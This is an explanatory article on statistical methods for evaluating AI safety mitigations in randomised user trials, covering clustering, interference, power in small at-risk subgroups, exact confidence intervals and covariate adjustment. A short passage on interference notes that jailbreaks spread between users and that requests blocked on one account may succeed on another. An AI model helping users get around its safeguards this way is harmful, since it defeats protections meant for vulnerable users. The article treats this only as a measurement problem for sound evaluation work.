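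In the banner trial, the average rate of bad responses per user is 10% in both arms, because each user's own rate stays the same, so the false effect disappears. This kind of average can differ from the result of replaying fixed prompts, since the mitigation may lead people to ask harder questions. But the difference between arms is still a real effect of the assignment, because each user has a definite rate in each arm. The exception is a user who would send no relevant prompts in one arm and so has no rate there.

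For the variance, define Dⱼ = (wⱼ/w̄) × (Ȳⱼ − Ȳ), where w̄ is the average weight and Ȳ the weighted average outcome across all users in the trial. With m users, of whom m₁ are treated and m₀ are not, the variance in large trials is

S₁²/m₁ + S₀²/m₀ − Sτ²/m,

where S₁² and S₀² are the variances across users of Dⱼ with and without the mitigation, and Sτ² is the variance of the difference between the two. This is Neyman's formula with one number per user, and the number of prompts does not appear in it. More prompts from the same people help only by making each person's average steadier, and even that can fail. In a simplified model, Li shows that if users and the assistant react strongly enough to each other, the variance grows with the length of the conversation.

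The central limit theorem of Schochet and colleagues requires many clusters, none with too much weight. With few clusters, the usual "cluster-robust" standard errors from regression software are too small. Schochet and colleagues simulated trials with 8 to 50 clusters. The usual method gave false positives in clearly more than 5% of assignments, so its intervals had less than 95% coverage, while their own method stayed close to 5%. As with subgroups of users, their method corrects for the number of clusters in each arm, while the usual method corrects for the total number. In a trial with four clusters per arm, this makes the usual interval about a tenth narrower than theirs. The difference matters when a company assigns eight schools or business customers, but hardly matters when it assigns thousands of users.

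### 647 workers and 680,676 chats

An experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba shows how far observations can outnumber clusters. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 customer service workers in August 2024. The company assigned 302 of them to supervise an AI agent that answered some customers, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. Together the workers dealt with 680,676 chats, or about 1,050 each.

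The more similar the outcomes of one worker's chats are, the less information these chats contain. If each worker has n chats, a standard formula divides the total number of chats by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two chats by the same worker. The result is the number of independent chats that would give the same precision.

| Correlation between a worker's chats | Equivalent number of independent chats |
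|---|---|
| 0 | 680,676 |
| 0.01 | about 59,000 |
| 0.1 | about 6,400 |
| 1 | 647 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the effective sample more than 90% smaller than the apparent one. Wang and colleagues therefore clustered their standard errors by worker. They also compared each worker with their own record from the two weeks before, which removes lasting differences between workers. But if the AI helps some workers more than others, more chats per worker can't average out that variation, so only adding workers would make the result much more precise.

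The experiment also has one good subgroup of chats and one doubtful one. In both arms, Alibaba labelled incoming chats as suitable or unsuitable for the AI, so Wang and colleagues could compare suitable chats across the arms. They found that customers' ratings of these chats fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

Wang and colleagues also examined chats that the AI handed to its supervisor, for instance because the customer had become frustrated. These handovers happened only in the treated arm, so the researchers matched each one to a similar control chat on twelve characteristics. Ratings were 0.93 points lower after the 954 handovers over frustration than in the matched control chats. This is a much less reliable estimate of the AI's effect, because customers who lose their temper with an AI might also have given a human a poor rating, and many of the matched control chats had calmer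 customers. Running the frustration detector on control chats would not have fixed this, because the AI wrote the replies in treated chats from the start and may have caused the frustration.

### When users affect one another

All these estimators assume no interference. Accounts shared by several people are easy to deal with, because the company can assign treatment and report results by account. One person with several accounts is a bigger problem, because a request that the classifier blocks on a treated account may succeed on a control account. The extra bad response in the control group then makes the classifier look more effective than it is.

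Jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around safeguards, can spread from user to user. Li's model rules this out by assuming that conversations with different users are independent, though Li notes that people may learn from each other. One jailbreak posted online can change thousands of outcomes at once, so an interval that treats users as independent will be too narrow.

If treated and control users share a queue for human review, the classifier could fill the queue and make control users worse off, and the trial would then exaggerate the classifier's benefit. At Alibaba, the spillover instead improved ratings by 0.09 points for chats that the AI never touched, apparently because treated workers had more attention to spare for them. If Alibaba had randomised single chats instead of workers, some of these improved chats would have been in the control arm, and the comparison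 would have exaggerated the fall in ratings.

A trial can detect interference by randomising in two layers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Directional AI Advice*, at a Chinese hospital that offered patients a chatbot before their appointments. They first assigned 117 physicians to an exposed group and 62 to an unexposed group. They then gave patients access to the chatbot for a random half of the exposed physicians' appointments and none of the unexposed physicians' appointments. Access reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%.

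The second comparison was between patients without access to the chatbot in the two groups of physicians. If physicians had changed their habits after seeing patients who had used the chatbot, they would have treated their other patients differently too. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against spillover in general, because patients had used the chatbot before just 998 of the 11,666 visits to exposed physicians (about one in twelve), and spillover might appear if most patients used it.

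The hospital trial also assigned appointments rather than people, so a patient who came twice could have access at one visit but not the other. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with only first visits, 70% of the total. The effects on prescriptions overall and on diagnostic tests remained, but a smaller effect on antibiotics was no longer significant.

An AI company could use the same design for its review teams. It would link each user to one team, pick some teams at random, and switch the classifier on for half of those teams' users and for nobody else. If the other half did worse than users linked to the remaining teams, the classifier would be taking up the reviewers' time. The precision of this comparison depends on the number of teams, so a company with ten teams could detect only a large effect.

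Public jailbreaks are harder to study because anyone can read them. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) deals with social influence by assigning whole clusters of connected users to the same arm. It notes that triggered analysis then needs a stricter assumption, that no user's trigger status depends on anyone's assignment, and checks this by comparing the number of triggered users per cluster between the arms. An AI company could cluster users by school or language, which would keep many shared tricks within one arm, but a trick posted in English on a popular forum would still reach both.

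## What goes wrong when the subgroup is small?

Even a very large trial may include few of the people its mitigation is meant to protect. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning. In the invented trial of 200,000 users, those shares would be 140 and 300 people.

Some people count in both groups, and the figures are weekly. If the company compiled its list over several months before the draw, the list would be longer but would include people whose crisis had passed. Counting messages instead of people doesn't help much, because each user is still one cluster.

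### Too few users to detect an effect

Power is the share of possible assignments in which a trial would produce a statistically significant estimate if the true effect had a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires a true effect about 2.8 standard errors from zero. That figure is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre.

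Write p₀ and p₁ for the shares of the subgroup that would receive a bad response without and with the classifier. If the arms are equal, each arm needs about

7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

members of the subgroup, where 7.84 is the square of 2.8.

Suppose that 8% of the 300 at-risk users would receive a bad response without the classifier. The trial then has 80% power only if the classifier cuts this to about 1.3%, a fall of 6.7 percentage points, which means preventing five out of every six bad responses. A common shortcut estimates the required fall by multiplying the standard error from the invented results, 2.74 points, by 2.8. The answer, 7.7 points, is a little too pessimistic because the standard error shrinks as bad responses become rarer. Both calculations rely on the bell curve. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't, has about 75% power to detect the 6.7-point fall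 if the classifier harms nobody.

A classifier that cuts the rate from 8% to 4% would be a great success, but this trial would detect the improvement only about 30% of the time. The table shows how many users the company would need for 80% power.

| Change in the bad-response rate | At-risk users needed | Trial size if 0.15% are at risk | Trial size if 0.07% are at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% to 6% | 5,100 | 3.4 million | 7.3 million |
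| 8% to 4% | 1,100 | 730,000 | 1.6 million |
| 8% to 2% | 410 | 270,000 | 580,000 |

Trials must be far larger when the outcome is rarer. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, which also halves the rate, the company would need about 9,300 at-risk users, or 6.2 million users in total if 0.15% are at risk.

When a subgroup has very few bad responses, no result can be statistically significant. If at-risk users receive only five bad responses in total, the most lopsided split is five in one arm and none in the other, which gives a two-sided Fisher p-value of 0.06. The subgroup needs at least six bad responses for a p-value below 0.05 to be possible.

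Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. If the true effect is −4 points, an estimate is significant only if it is about −5.4 points or lower. The significant estimates would average about −7 points, nearly twice the true effect. A company that published only its significant subgroup results would therefore exaggerate how well its mitigations work, even if every trial was sound.

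The relevant conversations are so rare that OpenAI supplements live traffic with a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, which it picks because they are likely to draw bad responses. Failures are much more common in such a test, so it takes fewer conversations to detect an improvement. But OpenAI cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic, and the test leaves out users' reactions, as does any replay of fixed prompts.

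### Intervals that miss the true effect

When a trial has low power, a wide interval can still show how uncertain the estimate is. The interval for the 300 at-risk users, from −9.4 to +1.4 points, does this fairly well. But in smaller subgroups, or with rarer outcomes, the interval can be much too narrow.

In the invented trial, 15 users are both known minors and at risk. Suppose one of them would receive a bad response without the classifier but not with it, and the other 14 would never receive one. The true subgroup effect is then −1/15, or −6.7 points.

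In half of all assignments, that one user is in the treated arm. The company then sees no bad responses in either arm, so the estimate is zero. The Neyman variance estimate is also zero, as it was for one assignment in the six-user trial, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0. This interval misses the true effect and makes it look certain that the classifier does nothing.

In the other half, the user is in the control arm. If that arm has eight of the 15 members, the estimate is −12.5 points and the interval runs from −37 to +12, which contains the true effect. The nominal 95% interval therefore has coverage of about 50%.

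Adding more users like the other 14 would not help. Even if the subgroup had 300,000 members, the interval would still collapse to zero in half of all assignments if the classifier changed the outcome for only one of them. Coverage depends on the number of bad responses as well as the number of people. The next table assumes that the draw splits a subgroup of 300 evenly, that the classifier prevents a few bad responses, and that nobody receives one with the classifier on.

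| Bad responses that the classifier would prevent | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 6 | 89% |
| 7 | 94% |
| 8 | 97% |

Coverage doesn't rise steadily with the number of preventable bad responses. With five, the interval misses the truth only when all five users are in the treated arm. With six, it also misses when just one of them is in the control arm, because the estimate is then slightly more than 1.96 standard errors from the truth. Aronow, Chang and Lopatto (2023) point out in *Fast computation of exact confidence intervals for randomized experiments with binary outcomes* that this erratic coverage is a known weakness of the usual interval for yes-or-no outcomes.

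The usual 95% interval can miss the true effect more than 5% of the time even when that effect is zero. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Algorithms for Exact Confidence Intervals in Randomized Experiments with Binary Outcomes*, simulated trials in which 8% of participants had the outcome whichever arm they were in. The interval contained zero in 88% of trials with 50 participants, 92% with 100 or 200, and 94% with 1,000. With 50 participants, only four have the outcome. All four land in the same arm in about one assignment in eight, and the interval then wrongly excludes zero.

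### Unstable standard errors and nearly empty arms

The company has to estimate the standard error from the same few bad responses as the effect, so chance affects both. The interval that collapses to zero is an extreme case of this problem.

Suppose that 12 of the 300 at-risk users would receive a bad response with the classifier on. If half of the 300 are randomly assigned to the treated arm, it will include six of those 12 on average, but anything from three to nine is quite ordinary. The estimated variance in that arm is nearly three times as large with nine as with three. When too few of the 12 land in the treated arm, the classifier looks better than it is and the standard error is also too small, so the company will be too confident in the result.

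Grading errors also matter more in a small subgroup, because each bad response changes the rate in an arm of 150 by 0.67 points. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable. If regrading changed two of the 12 bad responses in the control arm to acceptable, the estimated effect would shrink from −4 to −2.7 points.

In very small subgroups, the draw may leave one arm almost empty. For the 15 users, about 3.5% of draws put three or fewer of them in one arm. For a subgroup of five, such as at-risk minors who write in one particular language, 6% of draws would leave an arm empty and another 31% would leave an arm with just one member. Estimating the effect requires at least one member in each arm, and estimating its standard error requires at least two, because a variance can't be calculated from a single observation.

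Companies make this worse when they cautiously give a new mitigation to only a small share of users at first. If the company treated 5% of users instead of half, only about 15 of the 300 at-risk users would get the classifier, and the standard error would nearly double, to 5.3 points. The 300 include 15 minors, and in 46% of draws none of those minors would get the classifier.

### What a degrees-of-freedom correction can repair

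The usual remedy for an unreliable standard error is to replace 1.96 with a larger number from the t-distribution, which widens the confidence interval. The number is larger when there are fewer degrees of freedom, meaning that the variance estimate contains less independent information.

The simplest rule, the total number of observations minus two, goes wrong when one arm is much smaller than the other. Robert Bell and Daniel McCaffrey, two American statisticians, proposed a better one for regressions with few clusters. They asked how much the variance estimate would vary from sample to sample if outcomes followed a bell curve with equal variance everywhere, then chose the degrees of freedom to match. For a simple comparison of g₁ treated and g₀ control members, this gives

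(g₁ + g₀)²(g₁ − 1)(g₀ − 1) / [g₁²(g₁ − 1) + g₀²(g₀ − 1)].

| Treated members | Control members | Degrees of freedom | Number that replaces 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 298 | 1.97 |
| 7 | 8 | 12.7 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 12 | 3.1 | 3.13 |

The last two rows both describe 15 users, but the uneven split has only about three degrees of freedom because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the arm with three users. The simple rule would give 13 degrees of freedom in both cases. This kind of correction works well for outcomes such as test scores, and a t-distribution helped Schochet's intervals keep their coverage in subgroups of 20.

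The larger multiplier, 2.16, helps much less for rare yes-or-no outcomes. With one bad response among eight control users and none among seven treated users, the interval becomes −40 to +15 points instead of −37 to +12. With no bad responses in either group, the standard error is zero, so no multiplier can widen the interval. Coverage in the 15-user example therefore stays at about 50%.

The formula uses the sizes of the arms but not the number of bad responses, so with 150 users in each arm it changes almost nothing, even if only one of the 300 received a bad response. It also can't help when an arm has only one member, because the degrees of freedom are then zero.

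### Exact intervals for yes-or-no outcomes

Rigdon and Hudgens (2015), in *Randomization inference for treatment effects on a binary outcome*, developed two intervals whose coverage is at least 95% in a trial of any size. One of them extends Fisher's exact test by filling in the unobserved outcomes in every possible way, not just as if the treatment affected nobody:

1. Write down a complete table of potential outcomes that agrees with everything the company observed. The table implies some average effect.
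2. Work out what the estimate would have been under every possible assignment if this table were true.
3. Find the share of assignments in which the estimate is at least as far from the table's average effect as the real estimate was. If that share is below 5%, reject the table.
4. Repeat this for every table that agrees with the data. The interval runs from the smallest to the largest average effect among the tables that survive.

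The interval contains the true effect in at least 95% of assignments. One of the tables is the true one, and the test rejects it in at most 5% of assignments. Whenever the test does not reject it, the interval contains the true effect. This proof does not rely on a bell curve or a variance estimate.

The calculation is easiest when there are no bad responses. Suppose that seven of the 15 users are treated, eight are not, and nobody in either arm receives a bad response. Could the classifier have prevented three? The company would then have seen none only if all three users were in the treated arm, which has probability

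(7/15) × (6/14) × (5/13) = 0.077.

This is above 5%, so an effect of −3/15, or −20 points, stays in the interval. With four prevented bad responses the probability is 0.026, so the company can reject that table, and it can also reject every other table with an effect of −4/15. The same reasoning in the other direction gives an upper limit of +4/15. The exact interval therefore runs from −20 to +27 points, whereas the usual interval runs from 0 to 0.

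Now suppose that one of the eight control users receives a bad response. Before any test, the data already limit the effect to between −53 and +47 points. The effect would be lowest, at −8/15, if all seven treated users would have received a bad response without the classifier and the classifier would have protected the one control user who received one. It would be highest, at +7/15, if the classifier would have caused a bad response for each of the other seven control users. This range is exactly 100 points wide, as it is in every trial with a yes-or-no outcome, so the exact interval can never be wider than 100 points. Testing the tables narrows the range to between −40 and +20 points.

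The true effect in the 15-user example was −6.7 points. When the arms have seven and eight members, the exact interval contains the true effect whether the one user whose outcome the mitigation changes is assigned to treatment or control.

| Bad responses, control arm | Bad responses, treated arm | Usual 95% interval (points) | Exact 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 150 | 6 of 150 | −9.4 to +1.4 | −11 to +3 |
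| 1 of 8 | 0 of 7 | −37 to +12 | −40 to +20 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 of 7 | 0 to 0 | −20 to +27 |

Statistical software often offers another "exact" interval, which treats the number of bad responses in each arm as binomial, like heads in a series of coin tosses. Aronow and colleagues repeat the biostatistician James Robins's objection that the binomial model needs one of two doubtful assumptions, either that every user in an arm has the same chance of a bad response or that the users are a random sample from a superpopulation. Rigdon and Hudgens's intervals need neither assumption.

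The difficulty used to be computing time. For the 300 at-risk users, there are 2³⁰⁰ ways to fill in the missing outcomes. Only the number of users of each type matters, so many of these are equivalent, but Rigdon and Hudgens's method would still need about 1.8 million tests. *Exact confidence intervals for the average causal effect on a binary outcome* (Li and Ding, 2015) showed that if one completed table fails its test, others must fail too, which greatly reduces the number of tests. Aronow and colleagues reduced it further, to at most 4n log₂ n for n users in two equal arms, or about 9,900 here. They also extended the method to ratios of rates and to trials with missing outcomes, without assuming anything about why the outcomes are missing. The free R package *RI2by2* (Rigdon, 2023) computes the original intervals.

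These methods assume complete randomisation with fixed arm sizes, so to analyse a subgroup the company has to condition on how many subgroup members the draw put in each arm.

### What validity costs in width

For the 300 at-risk users, the exact interval is 14 points wide and the usual one just under 11. Some of the extra width is needed to guarantee coverage, but some comes from allowing for implausible tables.

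One table that keeps −11 points in the interval has 18 users who receive a bad response in either arm, 73 whom the classifier protects and 40 whom it harms. On average, this table would produce about 29 bad responses in the treated arm and 46 in the control arm, but the company saw 6 and 12. The test does not reject the table because it uses only the difference between the arms, not how rare bad responses were in both. With so many users whose outcomes depend on their arm, the difference varies a lot from one assignment to the next, so the observed difference of −4 points is not surprising enough to reject the table. The test does reject tables that have the same effect and realistic rates of bad responses.

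Li and Ding describe a simpler method that does use the rates and needs almost no computing. The treated arm is a random sample of 150 of the 300 users, and six users in that arm received a bad response. Standard formulas for sampling without replacement give a 97.5% interval of 6 to 23 for how many of the 300 would receive a bad response with the classifier. The 12 bad responses in the control arm give an interval of 15 to 37 for the number without it. Each interval misses the true number in at most 2.5% of assignments, so both are correct in at least 95%. This gives a 95% interval for the effect of (6 − 37)/300 to (23 − 15)/300, or −10.3 to +2.7 percentage points.

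That is slightly narrower than the interval from testing every table. But in Rigdon and Hudgens's simulations of small and medium-sized trials, testing every table gave the narrowest intervals on average among the methods that kept their coverage. The company should choose one method before it sees the outcomes, because the coverage guarantee would no longer hold if it calculated both intervals and reported the narrower one.

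In Zhang's simulations, the exact interval was wider than the usual one, especially when the outcome was rare. With 200 participants, half of whom had the outcome, the exact interval was typically 42 points wide and the usual one 39. When 8% had the outcome, the widths were 30 and 16 points, and the exact interval's coverage was practically 100%, above the nominal level. With 1,000 participants, both intervals were narrower, but the exact one was still twice as wide, at 14 points compared with 7.

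Part of that penalty comes from how Zhang's trials assigned people. A separate coin toss assigned each participant, and the estimate divides by the expected size of each arm, not the actual one. This makes the computation very fast, with at most 8 log₂ n tests, or about 66 for 300 users, but it also adds noise. In one of Li and Ding's examples, two of eight treated users and all eight control users have the outcome. Li and Ding treat the arm sizes as fixed and get an interval from −88 to −31 percentage points, while Zhang's interval for the same data runs from −88 to 0. A company that assigns users by coin toss can usually get a narrower interval by treating the arm sizes it got as fixed.

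If the company only wants to know whether the average effect could be zero, it can use Fisher's test and skip the search. For 12 bad responses against 6, the two-sided p-value is 0.22. In simulated trials of up to 300 people, Sudijono and colleagues found that Fisher's test detected real effects much more often than the search through all tables when the outcome was rare.

The main proof by Sudijono and colleagues covers only equal arms, though, and only about one random draw in 22 splits 300 users evenly. For unequal arms, they offer a safe two-sided p-value that is four times the smaller one-sided p-value. A split of 151 to 149 would therefore raise the p-value from about 0.22 to about 0.45. They expect that a sharper proof could reduce the factor of four.

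For the at-risk users, none of these choices changes the practical conclusion. Every interval includes both zero and a fall of nine points, so the company can't tell whether the classifier does nothing for these users or prevents nearly all their bad responses. To make the exact interval as narrow as the usual one is with 300 at-risk users, the company would need about 500, which means enrolling them at a higher rate, pooling several trials or running a much larger trial.

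## Does covariate adjustment help or harm in a small subgroup?

The intervals for the 300 at-risk users are wide, and finding more such users is slow. Covariate adjustment can improve precision without more users, because it uses facts the company already has, such as how often each user received a bad response before the trial. The adjustment has almost no downside with thousands of users, but with 15 it can produce a narrow interval that misses the true effect.

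### How adjustment removes chance imbalance

Lin (2013), in *Agnostic Notes on Regression Adjustments to Experimental Data*, borrows an example from survey sampling. A researcher wants the average area of the leaves on a plant. Weighing a leaf is quicker than measuring its area, so he weighs every leaf and measures only a few. If the measured leaves are lighter than average, their average area is probably too low an estimate for the whole plant, and he can raise it by the gap in average weight times the slope of area on weight.

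Each arm of a trial is a sample of the same kind. The company sees outcomes with the classifier only for treated users, but it knows everyone's history. Suppose 60 of the 300 at-risk users received a bad response in the month before the draw. Without the classifier, these 60 users each have a 20% chance of a bad response during the trial week and the rest have a 5% chance, which gives the usual 8% overall. The classifier halves both rates. The draw puts 24 of the 60 in the treated arm and 36 in the control arm, instead of 30 in each, which is not an unusual imbalance.

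| At-risk users | Treated arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| With an earlier bad response | 24 users, 10% | 36 users, 20% |
| Without one | 126 users, 2.5% | 114 users, 5% |
| All 150 | 3.7% | 8.6% |

The difference in means is −4.9 points, but the true effect is −4. The control arm looks worse partly because it got more of the high-risk users. Adjustment estimates the rate each arm would have if 20% of its users had an earlier bad response, as in the whole group. The treated arm is 4 percentage points below that share and has a slope of 0.075, so its rate rises by 0.3 points to 4%. The control arm is 4 percentage points above it and has a slope of 0.15, so its rate falls by 0.6 points to 8%. The adjusted estimate is therefore −4 points.

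The unadjusted estimate is still unbiased over all possible draws, but as Lin remarks, that is little comfort to someone who can see that this particular draw was uneven.

### How much precision is there to gain?

The gain depends on R², the share of outcome variance that the covariates explain. Adjustment removes this share from each arm's variance. If R² is the same in both arms, the interval shrinks to √(1 − R²) of its former width.

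| R² | Interval narrower by | Same gain as adding this many users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 100% |

In the example, R² is only 0.05 in the control arm and 0.02 in the treated arm, even though an earlier bad response makes another one four times as likely. Adjustment reduces the standard error from 2.74 to 2.68 points, the same reduction the company would get by enrolling 13 more at-risk users.

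Rare yes-or-no outcomes are hard to predict in this sense. When the predicted risks are accurate on average, R² equals the average predicted risk of the people who get a bad response minus that of the people who don't. R² can therefore reach 0.3 only if the company predicted an average risk of at least 30% for the people who go on to get a bad response. Suppose the company has an impressive model that can pick out a tenth of users who will receive half of all bad responses. If 8% of users get a bad response, R² is 0.15 and the interval narrows by 8%. If 1% do, R² is 0.02 and the interval narrows by 1%.

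Lin cites Schochet's review of eight social experiments, in which R² exceeded 0.3 only when the outcome was standardised test scores or the costs of Medicaid (the US health programme for people on low incomes) and the covariates included an earlier value of that outcome. The voucher trial also adjusted for earlier test scores, which made its estimates more precise. Policy-breaking responses are probably less predictable than test scores, except where the same accounts probe the safeguards week after week. The company can measure R² in its own logs before the trial begins.

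### Freedman's critique and Lin's reply

The usual way to adjust is a regression with one slope per covariate for everybody, which fits

outcome = a + effect × T + b × x,

where T is 1 for treated users and 0 for the others, and x is the covariate. This is the pooled regression. In two papers of 2008, the American statistician David Freedman analysed it with Neyman's fixed potential outcomes and found three problems. It can be less precise than the plain difference in means, even in large trials. Its default standard error can be wrong. And it is biased in small samples. "Randomization does not justify the assumptions behind the OLS model," he wrote, meaning ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a regression.

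Lin replied with a second regression, which gives each arm its own slope:

outcome = a + effect × T + b × x + c × T × (x − x̄),

where x̄ is the average of x over both arms. Fitting this interacted regression is the same as fitting a separate line in each arm and comparing the two lines at x̄, as in the calculation for the 300 users. Lin proved that in large trials it is at least as precise as both the difference in means and the pooled regression, whether or not the true relationship is a straight line.

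The loss of precision comes from using the wrong slope in the smaller arm. Suppose the company treats only 15 of the 300 at-risk users, and the classifier prevents every bad response, so the true effect is −8 points. Five of the 15 treated users have had an earlier bad response, where we would expect three. This history doesn't affect outcomes in the treated arm, because nobody there gets a bad response. But the pooled slope comes almost entirely from the 285 control users, for whom history strongly predicts bad responses. The pooled regression therefore adjusts for an imbalance that didn't affect the treated arm's outcomes, and moves the estimate from an unadjusted −7.9 points to −9.9. The interacted regression gives −8.

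When the arms are equal in size, the errors cancel. In the earlier example, the pooled slope is about 0.12, which is too steep for the treated arm and too shallow for the control arm. It adds about 0.5 points to the treated arm instead of 0.3, and subtracts about 0.5 from the control arm instead of 0.6, so the total adjustment is nearly the same. Freedman proved that with two equal arms the pooled regression does no harm in large trials, and that even its default standard error is safe. Lin complains that later summaries of Freedman's critique left this out.

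Lin also simulated a trial of 1,000 people designed to be unfavourable to adjustment, with slopes of opposite sign in the two arms. The table gives the standard deviation of each estimate, multiplied by 1,000.

| Share treated | Difference in means | Pooled regression | Interacted regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 93 | 171 | 81 |
| 60% | 49 | 73 | 50 |
| 50% | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| 40% | 78 | 80 | 59 |
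| 25% | 142 | 180 | 99 |

With a single covariate, the pooled regression can be worse than no adjustment only if more than three quarters of users are in one arm or the covariate is more closely related to the effect than to the outcome. Any launch that starts with 5% of users meets the first condition.

A simple remedy for the standard errors is to use the Huber-White or "robust" version, which Lin proved is accurate or too large in big trials for both regressions. The third problem, bias, remains in both.

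### Where the bias comes from

Adjustment can cause bias because the company estimates the slope from the same users. The adjustment is the slope times the gap between the arms' covariate averages. That gap is zero on average over possible draws, so a slope fixed before the draw would cause no bias. But the estimated slope also depends on the draw, so its product with the gap may not average zero.

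Suppose bad responses rise steeply only among the heaviest users. When randomisation puts many of these users in the treated arm, that arm has high average usage and a steep slope, so the adjustment subtracts a lot from its mean. When randomisation leaves them out, average usage is low and the slope is shallow, so the adjustment adds only a little. The adjusted treated mean is therefore too low on average. If the arms are the same size and bad responses rise with usage in the same way in both, the adjusted control mean is too low by about the same amount, and the bias largely cancels in the difference between the arms.

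The bias from adjustment shrinks in proportion to the number of users, while the standard error shrinks in proportion to the square root of that number. With 100 times as many users, the bias is 100 times smaller and the standard error 10 times smaller. Lin estimated the bias in an experiment at a Canadian university that offered 58 men study support plus cash for good grades and 99 others the support alone. Adjusting for school grades caused an estimated bias of 0.0002 grade points, against a standard error of 0.146. In simulations of this experiment that assumed no treatment effect, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value between 94.4% and 95.1% of the time, and adjustment made them about 7% narrower.

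With one yes-or-no covariate, the interacted regression estimate is the average of the differences between arms within the two categories, weighted by category size. Like the differences it combines, this average is unbiased in a sample of any size, provided each arm has somebody from both categories.

### Whose slopes should a subgroup use?

The company can estimate a subgroup's covariate slopes from the subgroup alone or from the whole trial. The choice matters most for the 15 users who are both minors and at risk. With three covariates, the interacted regression needs an intercept and three slopes in each arm, or eight coefficients for 15 people. The arms have seven and eight users, so only three or four observations per arm are left to estimate how much outcomes vary. A pooled regression within the subgroup has five coefficients, which leaves ten observations across both arms.

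Slopes estimated from the whole trial use none of the subgroup's information, because they come from 200,000 users and hardly change from draw to draw. Slopes estimated from the weeks before the trial don't change at all. Either way, the company subtracts slope × covariate from each member's outcome and analyses the result as it would any other outcome. If the slopes are fixed, the estimate is exactly unbiased, and Neyman's variance estimate is conservative as before. Schochet's adjusted subgroup estimator also uses the same slopes for every subgroup.

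The obvious objection is that the trial-wide slope may be wrong for the subgroup. It doesn't have to be right. With equal arms, the variance of the difference in means is 4/G times the variance of Mᵢ, the average of member *i*'s two potential outcomes. Write q for the slope the company uses and Q for the slope that fits Mᵢ best among the members. Adjustment then lowers the variance of Mᵢ by

(2qQ − q²) × (variance of the covariate).

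Adjustment reduces variance whenever the slope used, q, lies between zero and 2Q, where Q is the best slope for the subgroup. For the at-risk users, Q is about 0.11, so any positive slope below about 0.22 would help. If history does not predict the outcome in the subgroup, Q is zero and adjustment adds q² times the covariate's variance, the same amount it would have removed if q had been the best slope. With a weak predictor, both the possible gain and the possible loss are small.

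Slopes fitted among the 300 would be much less certain. In a control arm with 30 high-risk users and 120 others, the estimate of a slope of 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.08, so it could easily come out near zero or near 0.3.

When the two arms have different trial-wide slopes, the company has to compare them at the subgroup's average history, but it is easy to use the trial's average by mistake. Suppose 5% of all users had an earlier bad response, compared with 20% of the at-risk users. Software that centres the covariate on the trial average would report −2.9 points for the at-risk users instead of −4, because it estimates the effect they would have if only 5% of them had an earlier bad response.

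### Leverage and robust standard errors

A user's leverage is the amount their fitted value changes when their own outcome changes by one unit. It runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on the covariates. The leverages in an arm add up to the number of coefficients, which is four with three covariates and an intercept. The average leverage is therefore 4/100,000 in the whole trial and 4/7, or 0.57, in the arm with seven users.

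At a leverage of 1, the line passes exactly through the user's outcome, whatever it is. A user has this leverage when they are the only one in their arm with some trait. Suppose two of the 15 users write in Amharic and the company adjusts for language. The interacted regression then never works properly. In 53% of draws, each arm has one Amharic speaker, and both speakers have a leverage of 1. In the other 47%, both are in the same arm, and the slope can't be estimated in the other arm because it has no Amharic speakers.

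Leverage also distorts the standard error. Robust standard errors are calculated from the residuals, the distances between outcomes and the fitted line. A user with high leverage pulls the line towards their own outcome, which makes their residual too small. Statisticians have several numbered corrections for this. In the table, k is the number of coefficients, n is the number of users, and the average leverage is 0.1.

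| Version | Multiplies each squared residual by | At leverage 0.1 | At leverage 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HC1 | n/(n − k) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| HC2 | 1/(1 − leverage) | 1.1 | 10 |
| HC3 | 1/(1 − leverage)² | 1.2 | 100 |

HC1 applies the same correction to every user, so it does little about a few users with extreme leverage. HC3 approximates the jackknife, which recalculates the estimate with each user left out in turn and derives the standard error from how much the results differ. None of these methods works when a user has a leverage of 1, because that user's residual is zero, HC2 and HC3 divide zero by zero, and the jackknife can't calculate an estimate without that user.

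Lei and Ding (2018), in *Regression Adjustment in Completely Randomized Experiments with a Diverging Number of Covariates*, tested these corrections on simulated trials of 2,000 people, with 20% or 50% treated and up to about 300 covariates that contained some extreme values. Potential outcomes were fixed and only the assignment varied. With many covariates, every version except HC3 understated the true standard error, and coverage fell well below 95%. HC3 gave the best coverage. The bias was at most 15% of the standard error, too small to matter, except when they constructed outcomes to maximise it. In that case, a correction they derived removed much of the bias.

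They also tried capping each covariate at its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. With 159 covariates, this cut the highest leverage from about 0.96 to less than 0.1 and drastically improved coverage. Design-based inference allows capping as long as it doesn't depend on the assignment or the outcomes, because the theory doesn't require covariates to be in their original form. A company that adjusts for the number of prompts per user has good reason to cap that covariate if a few accounts send thousands.

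### Removing the bias exactly

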